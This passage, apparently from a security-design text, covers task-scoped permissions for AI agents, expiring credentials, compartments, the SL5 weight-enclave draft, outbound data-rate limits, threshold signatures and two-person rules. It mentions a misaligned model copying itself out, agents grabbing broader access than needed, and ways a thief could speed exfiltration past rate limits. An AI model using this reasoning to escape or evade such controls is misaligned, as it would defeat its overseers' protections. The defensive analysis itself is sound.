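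Much of the dispute concerns orders to strike first. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring Congress to declare war before the president could use nuclear weapons first. Scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would instead have the defence secretary confirm that an order to strike first is valid and the attorney general confirm that it is lawful. The president can dismiss both officials, so they are not fully separate trust domains, but dismissing them would take time and alert others.

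Opponents of these proposals object that allies depend partly on the threat of American first use, and that a response to missiles already in flight is hard to classify as either first use or retaliation. Both objections are serious, but the argument that a president must act quickly applies mainly to retaliation, since a president considering a first strike would usually have time to consult someone. Even retaliation may be less urgent than it seems, because American submarines at sea could probably survive an attack and respond later. The pressure to decide within minutes comes largely from land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy before they are launched.

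### Routes that nobody listed

The method finds only the routes that someone thought to list. If DigiNotar had mapped its approvals, smartcards and locked doors but left out the path through its web servers, the map would have looked reassuring. A map also goes out of date when someone changes a setting, as Childs did, or takes on a second job.

Software can search a list of permissions for dangerous combinations, but it cannot fully solve this problem. In the 1970s, the computer scientists Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a user who lacks a permission could ever gain it through a series of allowed changes. As *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* notes, they showed that no program can answer this correctly for every system unless the designer restricts how permissions can change. A laboratory can therefore check its routes more easily if it allows only a few kinds of permission change.

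Designers also have to judge who belongs to the same trust domain. Wu and colleagues advise working out the coalitions under each assumption when designers disagree, and marking a route as unresolved when nobody knows who controls it. In their example, they left open what the device's manufacturer could do and whether someone with physical access could bypass the Arbiter. At the laboratory, if nobody can find out whether the supplier of the backup software can read the backups, the designer should provisionally list that supplier as a coalition of one.

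## Limiting what each actor can reach

Once a designer knows which actors could exceed the loss limit alone, the most direct remedy is to remove any access they do not need. The laboratory's help-desk administrator, for example, could lose the power to reset the key holders' accounts and still do almost all of the job. But most actors need some dangerous access, so the designer has to limit how long it lasts, how much it allows or how many machines it covers.

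### Permissions for one task at a time

Most organisations grant permissions by role, so an employee in the finance department always has every permission that finance staff might need. Companies often set up AI agents this way too. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much narrower an agent's access could be if software chose its permissions afresh for each task. The study used 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. It covered 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, and an agent with all 15 scored 31.

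Restricting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of this total. Noyan then added a small language model that predicted from each task's description which permissions the task needed, and together the two measures removed 84.4%. But the score also counts the removal of permissions that a task requires, and 23% of the test tasks lost at least one. Those tasks would fail or have to wait for someone to grant the missing permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should remove required permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks while rarely granting too much, and no version met both conditions.

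An attacker who can alter a task's description can trick the model into granting too much access. Noyan therefore tested fixed rules that ignore the description. One rule bars an agent that can read the database from making web requests, unless its department's work requires both. While the model was working, the rules made no difference. Without the model, they reduced the access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair. A rule that intervened only when an agent tried to use the second permission would probably block far fewer tasks, but Noyan did not test one.

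AI agents are poorly suited to deciding how much access they need. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), they often pick a tool with broad access when a narrower one would do.

### Credentials that expire

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot whose maker, Salesloft, had thousands of business customers. A token is a digital pass that lets one program log in to another, and these let the attackers skip the normal login, including any second check such as a code sent to a phone. Security Boulevard's *Breach of Salesloft Drift OAuth tokens leads to Salesforce data theft* (2025) reports that they copied data from hundreds of organisations and searched it for more passwords and keys. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other online services that customers could connect to Salesloft's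 products. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, observed that companies tend to leave such permissions active long after they stop needing them, and recommended tokens that expire quickly.

An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. The slow thief at the laboratory, who sends out only 0.1 megabytes a second to avoid the alarm, would get 2.9 gigabytes of the weights before an eight-hour credential expired.

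Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft only if the thief cannot get new ones. A program that requests fresh credentials needs a lasting credential to identify itself, and a thief who steals that may be able to renew access indefinitely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the lasting credential prove only which program is asking. A separate check of the user, the rules and the proposed action would then decide what access to give. The main drawback of short-lived credentials is that all work depends on the service that issues them. If that service breaks down, everyone loses access as their existing credentials expire.

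### Spending and rate limits

Suppose each of the laboratory's 1,000 agents may spend $500 a day. An agent that wasted its full allowance every day would reach its $4,000 loss limit in eight days. As with outgoing data, the laboratory therefore also needs a cap on each agent's total spending. Only a person outside the agents' control should be able to renew it, after checking what the agent bought.

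If a $500 daily allowance resets at midnight, an agent can spend $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 two minutes later. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this.

Limits like these obstruct legitimate work when demand is uneven. An agent that needs $800 of computing time for one experiment has to wait or ask for an exception. If staff grant exceptions routinely, the real limit is whatever they will approve without checking. A limit also fails if it applies to each account and an actor can open new ones. The designer has to add up the spending of everything in one trust domain, much as banking supervisors add up loans to companies under common control.

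Rate limits can also reveal agents' attempts to gain more access than they have, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using them for this purpose.

### Compartments

A compartment is a part of a system with barriers around it, so that a fault or an intruder inside cannot reach the rest. It reduces the total harm an actor could cause, even if nobody responds in time. Compartments may be separated by network settings or placed in different rooms or buildings. They provide little protection if one administrator can enter them all or one password opens them all.

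Compartments also require more spare capacity. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, explains this with a service that runs on eight servers. If any server can handle any customer and one breaks down, the other seven share its work, so each needs little spare capacity. But if a customer sends a request that crashes any server that receives it, the service may pass the request from server to server until all eight are down.

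Amazon could divide the servers into four fixed pairs and assign each customer to a pair. A customer that brings down its pair then cuts off a quarter of all customers, including itself. Each server needs more spare capacity than before, because only one other server can take over its work.

Shuffle sharding reduces the damage further by letting the pairs overlap. One customer might use servers 1 and 4, and another might use servers 1 and 8. Eight servers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs. If customers are spread evenly over these pairs, a customer who brings down servers 1 and 4 cuts off service completely only for customers with the same pair, or about 1 in 28.

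Another 12 of the 28 pairs include either server 1 or server 4 but not both. Customers with those pairs lose one server, so their programs have to try the other when it does not answer. The remaining 15 pairs are unaffected. If customers' programs do not retry, or the surviving servers cannot carry the extra work, the damage will be much greater than 1 in 28.

Amazon developed the method for Route 53, a service that helps browsers find websites. Attackers often try to flood it with requests, and buying enough specialised equipment to protect every customer would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Amazon instead set up 2,048 virtual servers and gave each customer's domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers, so if an attacker overwhelms one domain's servers, every other domain still has at least two.

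The method protects less well against an attacker who poses as several customers. In the example with eight servers, two hostile customers with no server in common could bring down four servers and cut off 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21% of customers. Four such customers could bring down the entire service.

Overlapping compartments can also make theft worse. Suppose each server holds the data of all the customers who use it, and a thief takes over servers 1 and 4. With fixed pairs, the thief can read the data of a quarter of the customers. With overlapping pairs, the thief can read the data of everyone who uses either server, which is 13 of the 28 pairs, or 46%. Overlapping compartments may therefore suit a designer who wants to keep a service running, but separate compartments are generally better for keeping secrets.

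### One-way links

Compartments usually have to exchange some information. A one-way link lets it flow in only one direction. The strongest kind is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software change can reverse the flow.

DigiNotar could have used such a link to send its logs to a separate machine. The intruder could still have sent false entries, but could not have used the link to alter the true ones already stored there.

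The receiving machine cannot report an error or request missing data, so the sender has to repeat messages or add extra data for corrections, and cannot confirm that they arrived. The link also does not block harmful content travelling in the permitted direction. An inward link to the machines that hold the laboratory's weights would let in training data and programs, some of which might be malicious. It would stop the weights from leaving, but also the model's answers, which would make the model almost useless. A designer therefore needs a link that lets out answers but not the weights.

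### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that consulted security staff from AI laboratories and data centre companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND set out in 2024. The aim is to make this level available to laboratories by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

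The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The attackers may recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery, break into buildings or pick up signals that leak from computers. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory's systems as a kind of insider, although this draft contains no measures specific to it.

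The design has two nested compartments. The outer one is a network for developing and using the most sensitive models, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It may link several buildings through encrypted lines, but all its equipment must be in hardened rooms without wireless devices. The inner one consists of "weight enclaves", which contain the machines that need direct access to the weights, for instance to train or run a model.

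Only programs that have passed testing and carry a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run in a confined environment outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also want the chips to decrypt the weights only internally, so that an attacker who controls the surrounding computer still cannot read them. Current commercial chips do not fully provide this protection, and they cannot prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to send out the weights. The draft adds tiers of staff vetting and requires two people to authorise critical operations.

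Data from outside must stay in a separate area until software has screened it for attacks, such as training examples designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated opponents.

### A hardware limit on outgoing data

The last barrier is a hardware device that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to hold even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the theft. The device does not need to recognise stolen weights, because it slows all outgoing data equally. This works because, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used.

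The laboratory's one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, a thief would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy it out. If the laboratory discovers the theft and cuts the connection after seven days, the thief will have 75.6 gigabytes, or about 7.6% of the file.

That is well above the laboratory's limit of 10 gigabytes, which would pass through in about 22 hours. To stay within the limit when detection takes seven days, the laboratory would have to cut the speed to about 132 kilobits per second, at which the whole file would take 700 days to transfer.

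If nobody notices the theft, a limit on speed only delays it. The delay still protects the laboratory if the model is no longer valuable by the time the theft is complete. Thiergart and colleagues therefore say that laboratories should choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but they have not yet proposed figures.

A thief could shorten the delay by stealing from several copies of the weights at once. If four enclaves each hold a copy and have separate outgoing connections, a thief who controls all four can take a different quarter from each and finish in 23 days instead of 93. The laboratory therefore has to limit the total data sent out across all copies. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would save the thief as much time. Rinberg and colleagues say that weights are generally harder to compress than text, but that other researchers are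 looking for more compressible forms.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If they are not, the laboratory needs other controls. Suppose each of the laboratory's 1,000 agents writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second. At about 17 bits per token, their combined output is 850 kilobits a second, which just fits within a limit of one megabit a second but is more than six times a limit of 132 kilobits a second.

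Compression can help the laboratory. Rinberg and colleagues used language models to compress chat conversations to about a tenth of their original size without losing any information. If the agents' output compressed by the same factor, it would need only about 85 kilobits per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less data, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

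Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much stricter limit, allowing a powerful model inside the enclave to answer only yes or no. A weaker model outside attempts a problem, asks ten questions and revises its answer. On eight sets of test problems, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers that the weaker model got wrong but a stronger one got right. When the weaker model answered its own questions, however, it usually did almost as well, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it did better. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the extra attempts, and the experiment gives little reason to think that ten yes-or-no answers can replace a full one.

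A speed limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets. RAND points out that insights about how to train models can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. A page of text describing such an insight contains roughly 24,000 bits and would pass through even the slower connection in a fifth of a second. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights may need only a 256-bit key to decrypt it.

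AI companies have begun to use limits of this kind. Anthropic announced preliminary ones in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and said that setting them up had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. Its employees' access to the weights also expires automatically. The security standard Anthropic was applying did not require protection against states that specifically target the company, so it was much less demanding than SL5.

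### Training across several sites

The speed limit on outgoing data creates a serious problem for laboratories that train one model in several places. Under the draft, each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect enclaves directly. Anything too large to send within the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

During training, however, machines continually exchange updates to the weights. If the laboratory's two sites had to exchange a one-terabyte update just once a day, each would have to send about 93 megabits per second, or 93 times the limit in the example. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day by disk. Disks could be stolen in transit, so their encryption keys need separate protection.

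Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be safe enough against a state, and ask for evidence. If such connections can't be made safe enough, a laboratory would have to choose between this protection and spreading its training over several sites. Keeping the protection could then prevent it from training the largest models, if no single site has enough electricity for them.

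### Staged release and the CrowdStrike failure

Software updates can cross the boundaries between compartments, because the same company often updates machines in all of them. On 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, as The Hacker News (2024) reported, crippled millions of Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of these files caused Falcon to look for the 21st item in a list of only 20. When Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, Windows crashed.

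The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier files and the tests during development had accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The program that checked new files was wrongly designed to expect 21 items from Falcon. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* adds that CrowdStrike had not put these files through the same tests and reviews as its software updates.

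Many of the computers crashed whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

CrowdStrike corrected the list, made Falcon check its length and improved its tests. It also began to release these files in stages, first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups of customers. After each stage, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on how the machines are running, and it can withdraw the file if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where to install such files.

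If the first stage had covered 0.1% of machines, the July error would have crashed about 1,000 in every million. The company would probably have noticed quickly, because Falcon crashed the next time it applied the new instructions to activity on the machine. But staging the software alone would not have been enough, because the faulty code had run harmlessly for months before the new file triggered the error. A company has to stage every change that can affect how its software behaves, including changes to settings and data.

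Because CrowdStrike sends these files to counter new attacks, releasing them in stages leaves customers in the last group exposed until theirs arrive. Short stages reduce this exposure but catch only faults that appear quickly. The stages should also follow the boundaries between compartments, because a customer's second server can't serve as a backup if both servers receive a faulty update at the same time.

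Staged release gives less protection against deliberate harm. An attacker who writes a malicious update can make it do nothing until it has reached every group. An attacker who takes over the release system may be able to skip the stages, either directly or through a procedure meant for emergencies. CrowdStrike now lets customers delay updates, which could give stronger protection because the customers are outside the company's trust domain. However, this limits an attacker only if CrowdStrike's own systems cannot override the delay.

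The laboratory faces the same difficulty with the administrator who can rewrite the instructions of all 1,000 agents overnight. It could require each change to run on ten agents for a day before it reaches the others. This would contain most of the administrator's mistakes, but it would not stop a hostile administrator who can also change the release schedule, so somebody else has to control the schedule.

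## Requiring several parties for irreversible acts

If somebody else controls the release schedule, the laboratory's administrator can no longer change all 1,000 agents alone. Dividing control in this way suits any irreversible act, such as approving the release of the weights. A speed limit or an expiry date does little to contain such an act, because one approval is enough to do all the damage. The designer can instead give the power to a group whose members must all agree to use it.

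The best-known example is the two-person rule for American Minuteman missiles. When a launch order arrives, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. If the codes match, each officer inserts a launch key, and they turn the keys together. A second crew in another control centre must also check the code and turn its own two keys.

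The two key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, so an officer who overpowered the other and took the second key still could not turn both keys at once. The US Air Force also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An officer who turned a key whenever the other said so would not be exercising any judgement.

### Splitting a secret

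If an act requires two particular people, it cannot go ahead when either of them is ill. A threshold scheme, written k-of-n, lets any k of n parties act and prevents fewer than k from acting. The laboratory uses a 3-of-5 scheme, which requires any three of its five key holders to release the weights. Two dishonest holders cannot release them on their own, and the other three can still do so when two are away.

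If a computer counts the approvals, whoever controls the computer can act alone. Cryptographers avoid this by dividing the key itself. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into n shares so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that three points determine a curve of the form s + ax + bx², just as two points determine a straight line. For a 3-of-5 scheme, a dealer uses the secret as s, picks a and b at random, and gives holder number x the height of the curve at x. Suppose the secret is 7, a is 2 and b is 1. All arithmetic is modulo 13, so only the remainder after division by 13 is kept.

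| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 2x + x² | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |
| Share (remainder) | 10 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The secret is the height at x = 0, which no holder receives. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover it by adding three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third:

3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 9 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 7.

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 learn nothing about the secret even if they combine their two points, because each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one curve through those points, so more computing power would not help them. Real schemes work the same way but use a far larger prime number than 13.

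A holder who lies can spoil the result. If holder 3 reports 10 instead of 9, the formula gives 8, and nothing shows that the answer is wrong. Later schemes include extra public values that let holders check one another's shares.

A thief might also collect enough shares by stealing one a year. To prevent this, the holders can regularly update their shares by adding shares of a new random curve that has height zero at x = 0. The secret stays the same, but a thief cannot combine shares stolen before an update with shares stolen after it.

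### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method still has two weaknesses. The dealer knows the whole secret at the start, and some machine has to reassemble it before anyone can use it. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and from then on use it without anyone else's consent. Threshold signatures avoid both problems when the key is used to sign messages.

In one family of schemes, a computer converts the message into a number h, and the signature is h^s, where s is the key. Each holder does the same calculation with a share instead of the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 send out h^10, h^2 and h^9, and anyone can combine these using the multipliers from before:

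(h^10)³ × (h^2)⁻³ × h^9 = h^(30 − 6 + 9) = h^33.

The scheme uses a number system in which h^13 equals 1, so h^33 equals h^7, which is the signature the whole key would have produced. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work out the share 10 from h^10.

The holders can also create the key without a dealer. Each holder draws a random curve, privately sends every other holder one point on it, and then adds up the points they have. The key is the sum of all the holders' secrets, but nobody ever calculates it. The holders could be people, companies or states.

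The finished signature looks like any other, so investigators need separate records to learn which three holders took part. Requiring three holders to sign also protects only the key, so an administrator who can install a release program that skips the signature check can still send out the weights alone. Because holders approve whatever their screens show them, they should check each request on a device that the requester cannot alter.

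### Choosing k and n

Raising k makes misuse harder but makes it more likely that the holders cannot act when they need to. If each holder is corrupt with probability c, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them are corrupt is the sum, for i from k to n, of

C(n, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. A lock-out happens when at least n − k + 1 holders are unavailable, and the same formula gives its probability. If each holder is corrupt with probability 1% and unavailable with probability 5%, the results are:

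| Scheme | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance of lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.003% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000002% | 0.38% |

Adding a second key to a one-key system makes misuse a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of a lock-out. A 3-of-5 scheme makes both misuse and lock-outs less likely than a 2-of-2 scheme does. These figures depend heavily on the key holders being independent of one another. If a single event with a probability of 0.1% could corrupt three of the five holders, misuse would be about a hundred times more likely than the table shows.

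Corrupt holders may also refuse to take part, which raises the chance of a lock-out in the 3-of-5 scheme from 0.12% to 0.19%. A designer who doubts such estimates can instead choose k and n from the number of corrupt and absent holders the scheme must withstand. To withstand m corrupt holders, k must be at least m + 1. If those m might refuse to act while a others are absent, n must be at least 2m + a + 1. Withstanding two corrupt holders and two absent ones therefore takes a 3-of-7 scheme.

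The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied the same choice in voting in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They compare two burdens on each member of a group. The first is the harm from decisions that others make without that member's consent. It falls as the required majority rises, and disappears under unanimity because anyone can veto a harmful proposal. The second is the time and bargaining needed to decide. It rises with the required majority, especially near unanimity, when each member can demand something in return for agreeing. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, so it varies with the kind of decision.

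Suppose misuse of the laboratory's key would cost $1 billion and a lock-out $100,000. The probabilities in the table give an expected cost of about $10,000 for a 3-of-5 scheme and $2,300 for 4-of-5, so the stricter rule is better. If a lock-out cost $10 million instead, the expected cost would be about $21,000 for 3-of-5 and $226,000 for 4-of-5, so 3-of-5 would be better.

Unanimity protects only those who have a vote, so the five key holders might all agree to something that harms the public. The political scientist Douglas Rae also objected that Buchanan and Tullock give too little weight to the harm of blocking good proposals. He argued that a simple majority serves members best if they mind failing to pass a proposal they support as much as having one they oppose imposed on them. His objection is weaker for irreversible acts, because the holders can usually reconsider a release they wrongly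 refused but cannot take back one they wrongly approved.

### Agreement among members who may lie

A threshold scheme works when something reliable, such as a mathematical check, decides whether k members have approved. Sometimes members have to reach a common decision just by exchanging messages, as when several sites must shut down together but have no central machine that they all trust. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed that without signatures, such a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars.

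A group of three cannot guarantee agreement among its honest members if even one member lies. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. B hears "attack" from the commander, but C reports hearing "retreat". Either C is lying or the commander sent different orders, and B cannot tell which. Honest lieutenants must obey an honest commander, so B has to attack in case C is the liar. But if the commander is the liar, C did hear "retreat" and has to retreat for the same reason, so the two honest lieutenants do opposite things.

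Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said and then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each honest one still has two true versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are honest and see the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

The result extends to larger groups. If 3f members could tolerate f liars, three generals could tolerate one liar by each playing the parts of f members, but three generals cannot tolerate any. A group must therefore have more than three times as many members as liars, so a group of five can tolerate only one liar and a group of seven can tolerate two.

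If signatures can't be forged, a lieutenant can show the others the commander's signed order, and they can tell if the commander signed conflicting orders. The honest members can then agree no matter how many others lie. This assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If an attacker can delay messages indefinitely, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, even with signatures.

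### The DNS root key ceremony

The domain name system (DNS) translates internet names into the numerical addresses computers use. To prevent forgery, operators sign its entries, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single key for the "root zone", the top level of the system. A thief with this key could forge answers for any name. ICANN, which coordinates the system, manages the key through its affiliate PTI, which performs the IANA functions.

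IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year, including one scheduled for 12 November 2026. At each, participants normally use the root key to produce three months of signatures. ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one in January, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part in activating the root key, which is kept inside a tamper-resistant device. Restoring the separate key that protects the backups requires five of seven other people, who each hold a share of it. All of these people must come from separate organisations unconnected with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that signs the root zone from day to day. The higher threshold suits recovery, which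 is rarely necessary and could let someone copy the root key.

APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), by one of the officers, describes two safes, each controlled by a different person. One holds the devices and a laptop, and the other holds deposit boxes containing the officers' smartcards. Opening a deposit box takes both the officer's key and the ceremony administrator's guard key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). Three officers must stay while the device is active.

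The policy also lets each signature from a ceremony be valid for at most 21 days, and normally requires it to expire within 180 days of the ceremony.

However, the smartcards never leave the building, and the published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for all of them. If enough ICANN staff worked together, they could have the boxes drilled open and use the key without any of the officers. The officers' physical keys therefore serve partly to make misuse visible. To guard against misuse by its own staff, ICANN has to rely on divided duties, cameras and audits.

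### Deadlock and emergency overrides

In February 2020, a broken safe lock delayed a root key ceremony. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that the lock had failed during maintenance the day before, when staff were about to replace it. According to APNIC, a locksmith expected to drill the safe open in a few hours but took two days. Three officers, the minimum required, were able to stay, and the ceremony took place on 15 February. Having seven officers could not prevent the delay, but the schedule had enough slack to absorb it.

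The pandemic then kept the officers from travelling to the next ceremony. Kim Davies, who runs PTI, told the internet community that IANA could go ahead as planned, change the date and use only officers based in the United States, or hold a ceremony with staff alone. IANA chose the staff-only ceremony, which the facilities' designers had anticipated as a recovery measure.

ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the officers transferred the items in their care to different members of ICANN's staff near Los Angeles. Seven people carried out the ceremony on 23 April while the officers took part remotely and ICANN streamed it online. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that ICANN would not need another that year.

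Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the model. His concern was reasonable, because for one ceremony employees of a single organisation gave all three approvals that were meant to be independent. ICANN's precautions made misuse easier to notice but did not give outsiders the power to prevent it. Normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

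An override is another way to carry out the same act, so the designer should include it when listing the ways the act can happen. IANA's policy now requires the operators of the root key and the day-to-day key to agree before anyone makes extra signatures in advance, and the executives of both must approve. No plausible emergency requires the laboratory to send out the weights within an hour, so that act needs no override. For emergency access to the server room, the laboratory could require two key holders and alert the other three.

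### Approval without checking

Requiring two approvals adds little protection if the approvers don't read the requests. If the laboratory's 1,000 agents each ask for permission twice a day, someone reviewing all 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each, and would probably soon approve them by habit.

Adding a second reviewer can let more bad requests through. If one careful reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, 10% get through. Two reviewers who are equally careful and independent would let through only 1%. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, 25% get through. The laboratory can reduce this risk by asking for joint approval only rarely and having the reviewers record their decisions separately.

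### The second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit throughout each flight. When a pilot left to use the toilet, a cabin crew member would usually take the empty place.

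EASA then asked the industry whether this worked. EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports 3,784 respondents, 86% of whom were individual pilots. To stop pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analysed a weighted group of 268 answers. In this group, 165 disagreed that the measure was effective and appropriate, 81 agreed, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents mentioned new security risks, distraction and extra work for cabin crew. EASA cautioned that the survey might not represent the industry.

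In July 2016, EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide after assessing the risk. Under the new text, reproduced by OPSGROUP (2016), airlines were to consider how they screened pilots, how stable pilots' jobs were and what psychological support they offered. German airlines dropped the two-person rule in April 2017. Their trade association said the rule did not increase security and created other risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). One risk, according to the Associated Press, was the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", which could give a hijacker an opportunity.

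EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), published in May, restores the recommendation, although it is still not mandatory. EASA now says that experience suggests the added risks of requiring two people in the cockpit do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. It cites countries that have the requirement, such as the United States, China and Japan, and European airlines that kept the rule voluntarily.

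The main concern is now that a pilot will fall ill while alone in the cockpit. Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval* describes a Lufthansa flight in February 2024 on which the co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left. The captain called from outside five times and got no answer. The aircraft, carrying 199 passengers, flew on autopilot for about ten minutes before he got back in.

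To limit the added risks, EASA recommends training the cabin crew member, keeping them out of the pilots' seats and opening the door as briefly as possible.

Requiring two people in a cockpit gives weaker protection than requiring two keys to launch a missile. A missile won't launch unless both officers act, but an aircraft needs constant control, and either pilot can crash it without the other's consent. The second person can only notice the danger, open the cockpit door or try to intervene.

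Requiring several parties is sometimes not enough. Metz, Yamat and Marcelo (2026) report in *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny* that on 30 September 2026 a co-pilot on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly stabbed the captain in the cockpit. The aircraft plunged dangerously, passengers intervened, and it landed safely in Saudi Arabia. Israeli officials said the co-pilot appeared to have tried to crash it, according to The Standard's *Foiled flydubai attack clouds regional airline revival* (2026), but his motive was unclear.

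### Dual authorisation for model weights

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to approve critical operations, particularly those that involve the most important models or the keys that protect them. Laboratories are to enforce this technically, either by splitting cryptographic keys or with software that requires several approvals. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the hardened rooms that contain the equipment.

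For operations on model weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a "custodian", someone in the highest of the draft's five vetting tiers. This matters more as the number of authorised people grows. Suppose 20 people can give approval, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If any two can approve an operation, the chance that the group contains at least two corrupt members is about 1.7%. If four of the 20 are custodians and one of them must take part, the chance that a corrupt pair could approve an operation falls to about 0.6%. The custodians' stricter vetting should reduce it further.

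Those figures leave out deliberate recruitment. The state-backed attacker in the draft would need to recruit only two insiders. Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation partly by the limits on how well private companies can vet staff, but the same limits make it harder to rule out a second recruit. A laboratory facing such an attacker has good reason to require three or more approvals for the release of complete weights.

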